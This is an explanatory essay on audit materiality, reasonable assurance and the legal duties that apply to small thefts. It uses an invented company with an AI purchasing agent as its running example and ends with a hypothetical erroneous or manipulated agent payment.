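# Reasonable assurance, materiality and the losses that internal controls tolerate

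## What controls and audits promise, and how a loss differs from a misstatement

Internal controls are the procedures by which an organisation authorises, records and checks its transactions. Examples include approval limits, the rule that one employee orders goods and another pays for them, and the monthly comparison of the accounts with the bank statement. In a financial audit, an outside accountant examines the organisation's financial statements and gives an opinion on whether they present its position and results fairly. Both are selective, since managers put controls where a failure would do most harm and auditors test samples. Both provide *reasonable assurance*, a high but not absolute level of confidence that a control or an audit has met its objective. For most of this work, the objective is to produce accounts without serious error, rather than to prevent every theft, which would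 be much more expensive.

The calculations use an invented company with revenue of $2 billion and a pre-tax profit of $160 million. Its shares trade on a US exchange, and it buys goods and services for $1 billion a year in 400,000 payments. An AI agent makes 20,000 of those payments, worth $50 million, so its average payment is $2,500, the same as for the company as a whole. The agent is a *delegated system*, meaning software that may commit or pay an organisation's money within set limits. The exposure to be estimated is the part of that $50 million that the agent could misdirect before anyone noticed.

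### Who checks a payment

Five parties have some part in checking what the example company spends, and they look for different things.

The line manager runs the department that requested the goods. He knows whether they arrived, whether the price was sensible and whether anyone wanted them, and he watches his own budget. The controller, who heads the accounting department, seldom knows whether the purchase was a good idea. She wants each payment to match an order and a receipt, be recorded in the right account and agree with the bank statement.

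The internal auditor is an employee who takes no part in ordering or paying and tests whether the controls work as designed. The external auditor belongs to an independent firm and gives the opinion on the financial statements. At larger listed companies in the United States, the external auditor also gives an opinion on the controls behind those statements. *AS 2201* sets the rules for this second opinion. It is a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US public companies. The standard allows the external auditor to rely on internal auditors' work to the extent that they are competent and objective.

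The audit committee is a group of board members who oversee financial reporting and the internal and external auditors. It works from reports and rarely sees individual payments, but it does receive complaints directly. US law requires listed companies to offer a way to report questionable accounting anonymously, according to *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, a 2022 statement by staff in the accounting office of the Securities and Exchange Commission.

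How large a theft looks depends on what it is compared with. Suppose that $400,000 disappears over a year. That is 40% of a manager's $1 million budget, but only 0.04% of the purchases the controller sees and 0.25% of the pre-tax profit an external auditor considers. The person closest to the spending is therefore best placed to notice the theft, but may also have the best opportunity to steal. Where software does the buying, there may no longer be anyone in the manager's position.

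The rules make the company responsible for stopping theft. Under *AS 2401*, the PCAOB's standard on fraud, management is responsible for designing programs and controls to prevent, deter and detect fraud, and the board or audit committee shares responsibility for setting the tone and establishing the controls. The PCAOB also excludes the external auditor's procedures from its definition of a company's internal control, so a company cannot count the annual audit as one of its own controls. According to *General Responsibilities of the Auditor in Conducting an Audit* (2024), the release that accompanied the PCAOB's new general standard, one commenter warned that some investors believe the auditor drafts the financial statements, and the Board added wording to clarify that management prepares them.

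### Reasonable assurance for the auditor

The auditor's standards, the definition of internal control and US statute all use the phrase "reasonable assurance", but for different purposes.

Paragraph .14 of the PCAOB's *AS 1000* defines reasonable assurance for the auditor as a high level of assurance, but not an absolute one. The auditor obtains it by reducing audit risk, the risk of giving a clean opinion on materially misstated accounts, to "an appropriately low level". AS 1000 gives no percentage for "high" or "low". To provide this assurance, the auditor seeks to detect misstatements that, alone or in combination, would make the financial statements materially wrong, where "material" means, roughly, large or important enough to matter to a reasonable investor. Combinations matter because four hundred errors of $25,000, all in the same direction, would misstate the example company's accounts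 by $10 million, or about 6% of pre-tax profit, although no single error would matter to an investor.

The PCAOB gives two kinds of reasons why auditors do not promise more than reasonable assurance. Audit evidence is limited by nature, since auditors test selectively and many figures in the accounts are estimates. Also, people who commit fraud falsify documents. According to the PCAOB's fraud standard, auditors rarely authenticate the documents they inspect and are not trained as experts in doing so. Several people in collusion can also give the auditor explanations that are consistent but false. Procedures that work well against honest error may fail against fraud because people who commit fraud try to conceal it.

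AS 1000 replaced four older standards. One included a reminder that the auditor "is not an insurer", and another stated that auditors have no responsibility to plan their work to detect immaterial misstatements. Several commenters, mainly audit firms, asked the PCAOB to keep passages of this kind. They argued that the public would otherwise expect more than an audit can deliver, and one commenter feared that readers would infer a new level of assurance between reasonable and absolute. The PCAOB left most of the passages out, added a statement that reasonable assurance is not absolute assurance, and said that the meaning had not changed.

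In a 2022 statement, the SEC's accounting office called it "deeply concerning" that auditors so often begin a discussion of fraud with what they are not required to do. The staff thought auditors with that mindset may be less sceptical and find less fraud.

This looks like a dispute more about attitude than scope. The staff wanted auditors to search harder for material fraud and to stop assuming that small deliberate misstatements are harmless, but did not ask them to search for every small theft. Paragraph .14 still ties detection to material misstatement. The international standard, ISA 200, defines the term in almost the same words.

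### Reasonable assurance for management

Management uses "reasonable assurance" to describe a process that runs all year. The PCAOB defines internal control over financial reporting as a process that the chief executive and chief financial officer design or supervise, and that the board, managers and staff carry out, to give reasonable assurance that financial reporting is reliable. The process has inherent limits because people operate it. Employees can make errors of judgment, procedures can break down, people can collude, and senior managers can override controls. Safeguards can reduce these risks but cannot eliminate them.

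The definition covers three sets of policies, which treat size differently. The first concerns records that accurately reflect transactions in reasonable detail. The second is meant to give reasonable assurance that the company receives and spends money only as its managers and directors have authorised, with no minimum amount. The third deals with the unauthorised acquisition, use or disposal of assets, but only where this could have a material effect on the financial statements. An unauthorised payment of $2,500 by the example company's agent would therefore violate the second set of policies but be far too small to fall under the third.

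In practice, the material amount tends to determine which controls are examined. The PCAOB tells auditors that they need not test a control whose failure would leave no reasonable possibility of a material misstatement. For management's own yearly review, the SEC's *Commission Guidance Regarding Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* similarly describes a top-down, risk-based evaluation that starts where the accounts could go seriously wrong. According to Posner (2007), in *SEC's Guidance to Management on Evaluating Internal Control*, the SEC made clear that reasonableness is no "absolute standard of exactitude" and does not imply a single right conclusion. Two careful management teams may therefore choose different controls for the same purchasing system.

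The required yearly review is also limited to internal controls over financial reporting. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires the review, does not require management to assess any other internal controls, according to the SEC's *Staff Statement on Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting*. A check that only secures a good price for office chairs would seem to fall outside the review, so nobody would have to report on whether it works, even if the company very much wants such a check.

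### The prudent official

The legal use is older than the yearly review and rests on another yardstick. Congress wrote it into the Securities Exchange Act through the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, a law against bribery abroad that also regulates how US-listed companies keep their books. The Federal Reserve's *Section 13* reproduces the text. A company must keep books which, in reasonable detail, accurately and fairly reflect its transactions and what becomes of its assets. It must also maintain accounting controls that give reasonable assurance on four points:

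- that transactions follow management's authorisation;
- that the company records them well enough to prepare its financial statements and to keep account of its assets;
- that nobody has access to assets without authorisation;
- that someone compares the recorded assets with the real ones at reasonable intervals and acts on any difference.

Paragraph (7) then defines both "reasonable assurances" and "reasonable detail" as the level that would satisfy prudent officials in the conduct of their own affairs. The word "material" appears neither in that definition nor in the duties to which it applies. *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), the SEC staff's guidance on materiality, therefore concludes that what counts as reasonable here depends on the prudent official and not on a materiality analysis, so a company may in some instances break the law by recording immaterial items inaccurately.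 The bulletin gives the staff's interpretation and is not a rule of the Commission. The staff also admitted that they had little to go on, since they knew of only one court decision that discussed these provisions in any detail. On this point, though, the statute's wording supports them.

An investor considers whether a sum would change her view of the company, while a prudent official considers whether he would put up with it if the money were his. His answer depends partly on the cost of prevention. Harold Williams, then chairman of the SEC, said in 1981 that "thousands of dollars ordinarily should not be spent conserving hundreds." According to the SEC staff, the committee that settled the 1988 amendments added the prudent-man language to avoid demanding an unrealistic degree of precision, and it expected companies to weigh the cost of compliance.

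Suppose, using invented costs, that a second person at the example company could review each of the agent's 20,000 payments for $15 apiece, or $300,000 a year, and would catch every misdirected dollar. A prudent official would pay for the review if it saved $400,000 a year, but not if it saved $50,000. An investor would hardly notice either sum, since the larger is 0.25% of pre-tax profit. The standard is therefore stricter than materiality when prevention costs less than the loss. On these figures, though, the official could still reasonably tolerate a loss of up to $300,000 a year, 0.6% of what the agent spends, until someone found a cheaper check. The decision is harder in practice because no review catches everything and the official has to guess the loss in advance.

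In their statement on management's report, the SEC staff trace management's "reasonable assurance" back to this statute and its prudent-official standard. The degree of care is therefore the same, but management's yearly report concerns reliable financial statements, while the statute also requires the company to keep track of its assets for their own sake.

### Theft inside correct accounts

A *misstatement* is a difference between what the financial statements report and what the accounting rules require. A *loss* here means money or goods that left the organisation without proper benefit to it, whether or not the accounts are wrong. The two often occur together, which makes it easy to treat a test for one as a test for the other.

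Bookkeeping shows how a company can suffer a loss and still report the correct profit. Accountants record every transaction twice, once for what the company gave up and once for what it got or what the money went on. Suppose an employee steals $400,000 from the example company and none of it can be recovered. Correct accounts would reduce cash by $400,000 and record a $400,000 expense for the theft, and the profit of $160 million already allows for this. If the thief records the payment as office costs, cash and total expenses still change by the right amounts, so profit is correct and only the label on the expense is false.

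If the thief instead records the money as a receivable, a sum that a customer or supplier supposedly owes the company, no expense appears. The company seems to have exchanged $400,000 of cash for a claim worth $400,000. Total assets and profit are both overstated by that amount, and reported profit is $160.4 million. If the thief records nothing, the effect on profit is similar, but the books show cash that the bank does not hold.

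The table compares these cases with an honest mistake in which nobody takes anything. The accounts department forgets to record a $400,000 repair bill in December and enters it in January. The table leaves out taxes.

| Event | Loss | Cash in the books | Total assets | Pre-tax profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft entered as office costs | $400,000 | correct | correct | correct |
| Theft entered as a receivable | $400,000 | correct | $400,000 too high | $400,000 too high |
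| Theft not entered | $400,000 | $400,000 too high | $400,000 too high | $400,000 too high |
| Repair bill entered a month late | none | correct | correct | $400,000 too high |

An investor who reads only the profit figure cannot tell the last three rows apart, and the first row gives her no sign that anything happened. Strictly speaking, the false label is an error too. But published income statements usually combine office costs with many other expenses in one line, and a theft loss of this size might well be included in that line. If so, the published figures contain no misstatement. The books are still false, and the statutory duty to record transactions accurately and in reasonable detail applies to them.

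The cases also differ in which check finds them. The comparison of recorded with existing assets, the last of the four statutory points, exposes the unrecorded theft as soon as someone checks the cash account against the bank statement. It exposes the false receivable when someone asks the supposed debtor to confirm the debt, or when the debt falls due and nobody pays. Comparing the cash account with the bank statement does not expose the theft entered as office costs, because the two match. Somebody has to check what the company received for its money to find that theft.

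A loss can also occur with no misstatement at all. If the company pays $1.4 million for supplies that it could have bought for $1 million, and the supplies arrive, the accounts will normally record a $1.4 million purchase of supplies, which is accurate. The company is still $400,000 worse off, and the only evidence is what other suppliers would have charged, which the accounts do not show.

Auditing standards draw the same boundary. The PCAOB recognises theft as a source of misstatement, including causing a company to pay for goods or services that it never received. But its fraud standard covers only thefts that cause the financial statements not to be fairly presented in all material respects. The PCAOB's *Fraud Risk Resources* likewise states that the auditor's responsibilities focus on fraud that results in material inaccuracies or omissions in the statements. Although audit samples are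 not designed to find smaller thefts, an auditor may come across a sampled payment with no matching delivery and should follow it up.

The difference between the two grows over time. A false receivable stays on the balance sheet until someone removes it, so if thefts of $400,000 a year were hidden this way for ten years, the balance sheet would include $4 million of assets that do not exist, and the auditor would have a new chance to ask about them each year. If the same thefts were recorded as office costs, the company would still have lost $4 million, but each year's profit would be correct and the balance sheet would contain no false assets for the auditor to ask about.

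## How auditors set a materiality threshold

An auditor who finds $4 million of false assets on the example company's balance sheet has to decide whether the error is large enough to matter. US law describes what matters to an investor but does not set an amount. Auditors therefore choose one before they start testing, usually a few percent of profit, and derive smaller amounts from it for testing single accounts and for deciding which errors are small enough to ignore.

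### From the legal test to an amount

The legal test comes from *TSC Industries v. Northway*, a 1976 US Supreme Court decision. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have viewed it as significantly altering the "total mix" of information available. Whether an error is material therefore depends on what else the investor knows. If she already expects the example company to earn between $150 million and $170 million, learning that profit was $158 million rather than $160 million may not change her view.

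The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes US accounting rules, uses a different wording. It asks whether an error would *probably* have changed or influenced a reasonable person's judgment, according to Weaver's *What Makes an Audit Issue "Material"?*, a 2019 note by an audit firm. Neither wording includes a percentage.

An auditor cannot plan her work with a test of this kind alone. When she starts, she does not know which errors the accounts contain, but she has to decide which warehouses to visit and whether to inspect 50 invoices or 500. The PCAOB's *AS 2105* therefore requires her to set a materiality level for the financial statements as a whole and express it as a specified amount. She must consider the company's earnings and other relevant factors, but the standard gives no formula. It also says that auditors should stay alert to errors that would matter only because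 of their nature, though they ordinarily cannot design tests to find them.

She must use the same materiality considerations when she audits the company's internal controls.

### The calculation for the example company

The auditor begins with a benchmark, a figure from the accounts that represents the size of the business. Common choices are pre-tax profit, revenue, total assets and equity. The example company makes a steady profit, which its investors presumably watch, so its pre-tax profit of $160 million is the natural choice. She then takes a percentage of that figure to set materiality, which at 5% is $8 million.

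The 5% figure comes from audit firms' own practice. *Materiality Guidance of the Major Public Accounting Firms* (Eilifsen and Messier, 2015) compared the internal guidance of eight of the largest US audit firms and found that they agreed closely on benchmarks and percentages. This guidance allows between 3% and 10% of pre-tax profit, according to *The effect of audit materiality disclosures on investors' decision making* (Christensen, Eilifsen and colleagues, 2020). For the example company, the range is $4.8 million to $16 million, so two competent auditors could follow their firms' manuals and arrive at amounts that differ by a factor of three.

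The choice of benchmark can matter even more. One percent of the company's revenue would be $20 million, or 12.5% of its pre-tax profit. An auditor would have trouble defending that threshold for a company with steady profits, but revenue becomes a more attractive benchmark when profits are thin. If the example company's profit fell to $10 million for a year, 5% of it would be only $500,000, although the company would still be making about as many payments.

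The PCAOB requires auditors to set a separate, lower materiality level for any account or disclosure where an error below the general threshold would be substantially likely to influence a reasonable investor. Suppose the example company rents a warehouse from its chief executive for $1 million a year. An investor may care about a $500,000 error in that rent, even though it is only 0.3% of profit, because the chief executive has a conflict of interest. Ordinary purchases of supplies would seldom need a lower level, so most of what the AI agent buys would fall under the general $8 million threshold.

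The auditor also needs a lower amount for testing single accounts, because errors add up. Suppose the example company overstates inventory by $5 million and receivables by $4 million. Neither error reaches its materiality of $8 million, but together they overstate assets by $9 million. Auditors set the lower amount, called *tolerable misstatement*, so that the errors they miss and those the company leaves uncorrected are unlikely to add up to a material error. At 75% of materiality, tolerable misstatement is $6 million for this company. International standards call a similar amount performance materiality.

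The $2 million margin makes it less likely that undetected errors add up to a material amount, but does not rule it out. Two accounts could each contain an undetected error of $5 million. Honest errors are unlikely to add up this way because they go in both directions and partly cancel out. Someone who wants to inflate profit will push all the errors the same way, so the margin gives less protection against fraud. The auditor must also consider misstatements found in earlier audits, and may set a lower percentage for a company with a poor record.

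Finally, the auditor lists the misstatements she finds so that she can consider them together at the end. To keep the list manageable, she sets a *clearly trivial amount* and leaves out anything smaller. At 5% of materiality, this is $400,000. Twenty errors of that size in the same direction would add up to $8 million, so the amount is only safe if errors just below it are rare.

| Amount | Percentage used | Example company | Equivalent in average payments of $2,500 | Requirement in AS 2105 |
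|---|---|---|---|---|
| Materiality | 5% of pre-tax profit | $8 million | 3,200 | A specified amount |
| Tolerable misstatement | 75% of materiality | $6 million | 2,400 | Less than materiality |
| Clearly trivial amount | 5% of materiality | $400,000 | 160 | None |

The PCAOB does not prescribe any of the three percentages. $8 million is 16% of the AI agent's annual spending, and the clearly trivial amount is 0.8% of it.

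The amounts can change during the audit. If the auditor planned on a profit of $160 million and the final figure is $100 million, materiality at 5% of profit falls from $8 million to $5 million, which is less than the $6 million she has been using as tolerable misstatement. The PCAOB requires her to reconsider her amounts when the estimates behind them prove significantly wrong. If the new amounts are lower, she must also consider whether she has done enough testing and do more where necessary.

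### The amounts auditors actually use

US auditors do not have to publish their materiality amounts, so researchers long had to infer them from evidence such as firm manuals and the errors that companies chose to correct. *Auditors' Quantitative Materiality Judgments* (Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper, 2019) instead uses the amounts that the eight largest audit firms reported to PCAOB inspectors. The data cover 2,150 companies and 4,284 annual audits inspected between 2005 and 2015.

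Pre-tax profit was the most common benchmark, reported in 59.7% of the sample. Auditors who used it applied 5.31% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.24 percentage points, according to the summary by Christensen and colleagues. For the example company, the average would give a threshold of $8.5 million, and one standard deviation either way would give a range of about $6.5 million to $10.5 million, so the $8 million calculated above is typical.

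Choudhary and colleagues conclude that auditors do not simply apply the 5% rule. Pre-tax profit, revenue and total assets together explain about 90% of the variation in the dollar amounts, and the weight of each depends on the company's circumstances, including its financial performance. Auditors may still have considerable discretion. When a sample includes companies of very different sizes, size will explain most of the variation in almost any dollar figure, and the amount for a particular company can be well above or below the prediction.

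The PCAOB chooses many of its inspections because it suspects problems, so the sample may not represent all audits. The researchers tested for this bias and thought it was probably not serious, but they could not rule it out.

More importantly, they found that when auditors chose amounts near the top of the normal range, the audits took fewer hours and cost less, and the auditors proposed smaller corrections to the accounts. In the extreme cases, the companies also had to restate their published accounts more often. Auditors may set higher amounts for companies with cleaner accounts, but that is unlikely to be the full explanation, because those companies should have had fewer restatements. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a high threshold can let through errors that companies have to correct later.

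In the United Kingdom, auditors must state the materiality threshold in their report. The 2025 audit report of Zotefoams, a British maker of plastic foam, follows almost the same steps as the example above. The auditor set overall materiality at £1,023,000, or 5% of profit before tax. It explained that managers use profit before tax as their main measure of performance and that investors would be expected to look at it too. Performance materiality was £716,000, or 70% of overall materiality, and the triviality level was £51,000, or 5%. A year earlier, overall materiality had been £700,000, so an error of £900,000 would have exceeded the threshold in 2024 but not in 2025.

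The auditor of NCC Group, a British cyber security company, instead set materiality at 1% of revenue, or £3 million, according to the company's *Annual report and accounts*. Performance materiality was 75% of this, or £2.25 million. The auditor described that as the middle of its normal range and chose it after considering past misstatements, the risk that errors would add up and how well the controls worked. It agreed to report misstatements above £150,000 to the audit committee, again 5% of overall materiality.

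Other British reports give similar figures for performance materiality. Brooks Macdonald's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025* (2025) gives 75% of overall materiality, and Unite Group's *Independent Auditor's Report* gives 70%, citing the company's control environment and the auditor's past experience. These reports show auditors following the textbook steps in practice, though they are too few to establish what is normal.

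The percentages are less decisive once someone has found an error. In *The Materiality of Accounting Errors*, Acito, Burks and Johnson studied letters between companies and SEC staff about errors in published accounts. In most of the cases, managers argued that an error was immaterial even though it exceeded 5% of earnings, often by a wide margin and in several periods. They usually admitted this and gave other reasons why the error did not matter. These cases are not typical, since they come from correspondence with the regulator, and managers have an interest in avoiding a correction. But they show that 5% is not an automatic limit in practice. An error well below 5% can also be material because of its nature.

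### Whether investors would choose the same amount

The legal test refers to a reasonable investor, but the auditor sets the materiality amount without asking investors. An experiment by Christensen and colleagues gives some idea of how investors respond to that amount. They asked 246 professional investors in the United States and Britain to act as the manager of a fund that held 3% of a fictional tool exporter's shares or debt. The investors could change the holding to anything from 1% to 5%. Some saw an audit report with materiality of $11.5 million, or 4% of pre-tax profit. Others saw $29 million, or 10%, and a control group saw no amount.

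A lower threshold normally means more audit work and more precise accounts, so the researchers expected investors to prefer it. Publishing a threshold made no detectable difference compared with the control group. Among investors who saw one, those given the *higher* threshold chose slightly larger holdings, 3.50% on average against 3.28%. They may have taken a low threshold as a sign of a risky company. To test this, the researchers ran two further experiments with 91 British investors and told them whether the risk had changed. The investors' decisions did not depend on whether the auditor had raised or lowered the threshold. When asked how materiality relates to audit effort and risk, fewer than one in ten gave the answers that audit theory predicts.

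This is awkward for regulators who want auditors to publish the amount so that investors can judge the audit. It is weaker evidence about whether the amounts are right, because the participants reacted to a threshold in an audit report and were not asked how they would react to an actual error of $11.5 million or $29 million. An investor might misunderstand the threshold and still care a lot about the error. But the experiment gives no reason to think that investors would notice, or object, if the example company's auditor used $16 million rather than $8 million.

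### Small errors that build up over the years

An error that falls below the threshold for one year's accounts can grow past it if it recurs. Suppose the example company overstates an asset by another $2 million every year, which raises each year's profit by the same amount. The annual error is 1.25% of profit, well below the $8 million threshold, but after five years the balance sheet contains $10 million of assets that do not exist.

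Companies used to measure such errors in two ways. The *rollover* approach counts only the $2 million that arose in this year's profit. The *iron curtain* approach counts the full $10 million needed to correct the year-end balance sheet, regardless of when the error arose. A company that used only the rollover approach could call the error immaterial every year. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 108* (2006) describes companies that let errors grow until removing them would have distorted a year's profit. These companies then argued that the errors should stay on the balance sheet permanently.

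The iron curtain approach also has a weakness, because it doesn't count how correcting an old error affects the current year. In one of the bulletin's examples, a company recorded $110 of revenue too early at the end of last year and $50 too early at the end of this year. The balance sheet is wrong by only $50. But this year's revenue omits the $110 and includes the $50, so it is $60 too low, and the rollover approach gives the larger error.

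The SEC staff therefore want companies to measure errors both ways and to correct the accounts if either result is material. Like the earlier bulletin on materiality, this is the staff's interpretation, not a Commission rule. For the example company, the iron curtain figure equals the threshold in the fourth year and exceeds it in the fifth.

If the company removes the whole $10 million error in the fifth year, it charges that year with $8 million that belongs to the previous four, so that year's profit is $8 million too low. If that understatement is material, the staff expect the company to correct the earlier years' figures instead, even though the error in each of them was immaterial. The company does not have to amend its old reports and can make the change the next time it files those years' accounts.

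Measuring the whole balance also helps with errors that are below the clearly trivial amount in any one year but add up over several. A false receivable that grows by $300,000 a year is below the $400,000 limit in the first year. In the second year it is $600,000, and an auditor who finds it and measures it in full has to add it to her list of misstatements.

This safeguard does not work for theft that the company records as an expense. Such theft leaves no false asset on the balance sheet, so both approaches give an error of zero, even after five years of thefts at $2 million a year.

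### One percentage for companies of every size

A fixed percentage produces very large amounts at very large companies. At a company a hundred times the size of the example company, with a pre-tax profit of $16 billion, materiality at 5% is $800 million, tolerable misstatement is $600 million and the clearly trivial amount is $40 million. The auditor could find a $30 million error and leave it off her list as clearly trivial.

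The larger company's higher threshold is less strange from an investor's point of view. If she puts $10,000 into either company at the same price per dollar of profit, and that company has overstated its profit by 5%, she has paid roughly $500 too much, whether the error was $8 million or $800 million. An $8 million threshold would also be impractical at the larger company. It would be 0.05% of profit, and accounts contain many estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay, that nobody can make with that precision.

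The PCAOB requires a group's auditor to set tolerable misstatement for each location or business unit below materiality for the whole group, and low enough that errors across the units are unlikely to add up to a material total. If the larger company consisted of a hundred units like the example company, its auditor could not test each of them against $800 million. The standard does not specify how much lower the amount must be, so it can be more than the $6 million that an auditor would use if the unit were a separate company.

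The materiality threshold for one company within a group can be lower or higher than the threshold for the whole group. Zotefoams' auditor used £587,000 for the parent company's own accounts, a little over half the group figure. NCC Group's auditor used 1% of total assets for the parent company, which came to £3.2 million, slightly more than the £3 million for the whole group.

Investors have a sound reason to accept a materiality threshold that rises with earnings, but it only covers the accuracy of the accounts. Someone who wants to prevent losses has no reason to tolerate a hundred times as much theft because a company earns a hundred times as much. A thief can buy the same things with $30 million whether it came from a large company or a small one. If a control costing $1 million a year would prevent that theft, the prudent official in the US statute would pay for it at either company.

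## Why a small misstatement can still be material or unlawful

An $8 million materiality threshold gives an auditor a reason to spend little time on small errors. But a particular small error may still be harmful, and the threshold does not permit the company to make one deliberately. According to a 1999 SEC press release, a growing number of companies in the late 1990s were using adjustments they called immaterial to manage their reported earnings. SEC staff responded in August 1999 with Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99.

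### The 4% example

The bulletin begins with a company whose errors together overstate net income by 4% and earnings per share by two cents. The managers and the auditor decide that the errors are immaterial because no single item is wrong by more than 5%. The SEC staff disagreed. They accepted that a threshold such as 5% can support a preliminary assumption that an error is unlikely to matter, but only as a first step before looking at the circumstances. They wrote that relying on a percentage alone "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law."

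If two cents is 4%, the company actually earned 50 cents a share and reported 52. If analysts had forecast 51 cents, the error would have made the company appear to beat the forecast when it had missed it, and many investors would want to know that. At the example company, a 4% error in pre-tax profit would be $6.4 million, which is also below the auditor's threshold.

The staff listed nine circumstances that may make a small misstatement material. In six of them, the error affects how the company compares with a reference point. It may hide a change in earnings or another trend, hide a failure to meet analysts' forecasts, or turn a loss into a profit. It may also affect whether the company complies with a regulation or the terms of a loan, or whether its managers receive a bonus. How much the error matters then depends on how close the company was to that point. The example company's bank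 might be able to demand repayment if pre-tax profit falls below $160 million. If true profit is $159.9 million, an overstatement of $100,000 would hide a breach of the loan's terms, even though it is only a quarter of the auditor's clearly trivial amount.

A small error can also be material if it affects a part of the business that plays a significant role in its operations or profits, or if it conceals an unlawful transaction. The last circumstance is how precisely the item can be measured. An honest estimate of a lawsuit's cost may be wrong by $1 million, but a company knows to the cent what it paid a supplier, so there is less excuse for an error in recording a payment.

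The list is not exhaustive. For example, if managers expect news of an error to move the share price sharply, they should take that into account. But each factor applies only to a misstatement, so a theft that leaves the published figures correct may fall outside the list.

### What intent adds

The staff wrote that "the intent of management does not render a misstatement material", but that it "may provide significant evidence of materiality." A deliberate $1 million overstatement of the example company's profit is no larger than an accidental one, but the managers presumably thought it would influence people who read the accounts, and they know those readers well. *Earnings Management and the Abuse of Materiality* (Grant, Depree and Grant, 2000) quotes Arthur Levitt, then chairman of the SEC, asking "why do they work so hard to create these errors?" about managers who excuse deliberate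 errors as too small to matter.

This argument works when someone misstates accounts to influence investors, but it is weaker when a thief records a stolen $40,000 as office costs, because he wants nobody to notice the entry. His intent shows that he was hiding something, but it is only weak evidence that investors would care about the amount.

An error is not immaterial just because nobody intended to mislead. Some companies told the SEC's staff that an error was immaterial because many other companies had made the same one, which showed that it was unintentional. Munter (2022), then the SEC's acting chief accountant, rejected this reasoning in *Assessing Materiality*. An investor who relied on a profit figure that was $10 million too high is no better off if the error was unintentional.

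The bulletin treats ordinary mistakes more leniently. Its definition of intentional misstatements excludes insignificant errors that arise from systems and recurring processes in the normal course of business. Grant and colleagues point out that the staff did not want companies to have to correct every clerical error or forgotten supplier invoice, even when managers know about it.

The SEC's case against W. R. Grace shows the kind of conduct the staff had in mind. According to Grant and colleagues, Grace's managers wanted steady earnings growth at a unit called National Medical Care. In good periods they put surplus profit into a reserve, an amount set aside for future costs, and in lean periods they used the reserve to raise earnings. The auditors described the practice in a 1991 memo, when they expected the reserves to reach $23 million by year-end. They proposed reversing the reserves,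 but the managers refused, and the auditors used a generous materiality standard to justify a clean opinion. The SEC sued Grace in December 1998.

Grace's managers changed reported profit on purpose, and the $23 million involved was small only compared with a large company. The case is therefore good evidence that deliberate misstatements below a percentage threshold can lead to enforcement, but much weaker evidence about what the SEC would do if an employee stole $40,000.

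### Two duties that apply below materiality

Section 13(b)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act, which requires accurate books "in reasonable detail", applies the prudent-official standard rather than materiality. The SEC staff suggest that a company deciding whether it is reasonable to leave an error in its books also consider how significant the error is, how it arose, what it would cost to correct and how clear the accounting rules are. A bookkeeper could correct a false $40,000 entry in a few minutes, so the company would have little excuse for keeping it once someone had pointed it out.

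Criminal liability is narrower. *Title 15* of the U.S. Code limits it to people who knowingly falsify the books, or who knowingly circumvent or fail to implement a system of accounting controls. The prohibition covers anyone, from a clerk to a chief executive. The SEC staff noted in 1999 that courts had generally found no right to bring a private lawsuit under these provisions, so investors have little power to enforce them.

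The auditor has a separate duty under Section 10A of the same act, also in the U.S. Code's *Title 15*. If she learns that an illegal act may have occurred, she must determine whether it is likely to have occurred and consider how it could affect the accounts, including through fines and damages. She must then inform the appropriate level of management and make sure the audit committee knows. This applies whether or not the act has a material effect, unless it is "clearly inconsequential". The statute does not define that phrase or set an amount for it, so the auditor cannot assume it covers everything below her clearly trivial amount of $400,000.

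Materiality matters again if the company does nothing. The auditor must report her conclusions to the full board only if the act has a material effect, senior managers and the board have not taken timely and appropriate action, and she expects that failure to make her change her usual audit report or resign. The company then has one business day to notify the SEC and send her a copy of the notice. If the copy does not arrive, she must send her own report to the SEC, even if she resigns. For a $40,000 theft, her duty to report would normally end with the audit committee.

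Section 10A also requires auditors to have procedures only for detecting illegal acts that would have a direct and material effect on the accounts. They must report smaller ones they learn of, but need not search for them. An opinion article, Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Rightly Paused New Plan for Illegal Act Reporting*, adds that auditors may rely mainly on management to judge whether a suspected illegal act took place. That is a weak safeguard when the suspects are managers. The PCAOB proposed in June 2023 to replace its standard on illegal acts but has since paused the plan.

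### An executive, a clerk and an AI agent

Suppose the example company's chief financial officer has the company pay $40,000 for a family holiday without the board's approval and records it as business travel. The sum is 0.025% of pre-tax profit, and total expenses are correct. Investors may still care, because the person who took the money also supervises the accounts. Even the 5% rule of thumb that the staff criticised made an exception for self-dealing and theft by senior managers.

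Whether the payment makes the financial statements materially wrong depends on what the company had to disclose. If the accounting rules required the company to report it as a transaction with an executive, leaving it out is a misstatement that conceals an unlawful transaction. If they did not, there may be no misstatement to assess. Either way, the executive has knowingly falsified the books. An auditor who discovers the falsification would find it hard to call it clearly inconsequential, since auditors treat fraud by senior managers as a sign of a material weakness. The auditing standard in force when the staff wrote their bulletin required auditors to report any fraud involving senior management directly to the audit committee, but fraud by other employees only if it caused a material misstatement.

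Now suppose a clerk steals $400,000 and records it as office costs. This is ten times as much money, but it is probably less likely to be material, because the published profit is still correct and the clerk has no influence over the rest of the accounts. If she had recorded the money as a receivable instead, the accounts would be misstated, and the auditor would have to consider that the misstatement concealed a theft.

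The clerk has knowingly falsified the books, but the company has not necessarily broken the law. It must have controls that give reasonable assurance, and a theft can get past reasonable controls. The auditor's duty to report the theft depends partly on what counts as an illegal act. The PCAOB's standard, quoted by the Center for Audit Quality (2021), covers acts by the company and by employees acting on its behalf, but not personal misconduct unrelated to their business activities. That definition probably excludes the theft, because the clerk was stealing from the company rather than acting for it. Section 10A more broadly covers any act that violates any law, so the auditor should tell the audit committee about a theft of this size.

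*No Need to Change SEC Guidance on Materiality* (Ho, 2024) reports a discussion among experts before an SEC advisory committee. Joseph Grundfest, a law professor and former SEC commissioner, described an employee who embezzles $50,000 from a company with $500 billion in assets. Managers could easily call the loss immaterial, but Grundfest asked what in the company's systems allowed the theft and what else the employee could have stolen.

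The AI agent is the hardest case because it is unclear whose intent counts. Suppose it pays $40,000, the same amount as the executive's holiday cost, to a supplier that delivers nothing, and records the payments as office supplies. If an employee or an outsider manipulated the agent, that person's intent counts, and the case resembles the clerk's theft. If the agent misread an invoice, nobody intended the error, and the payments look like the system errors that the staff were willing to tolerate.

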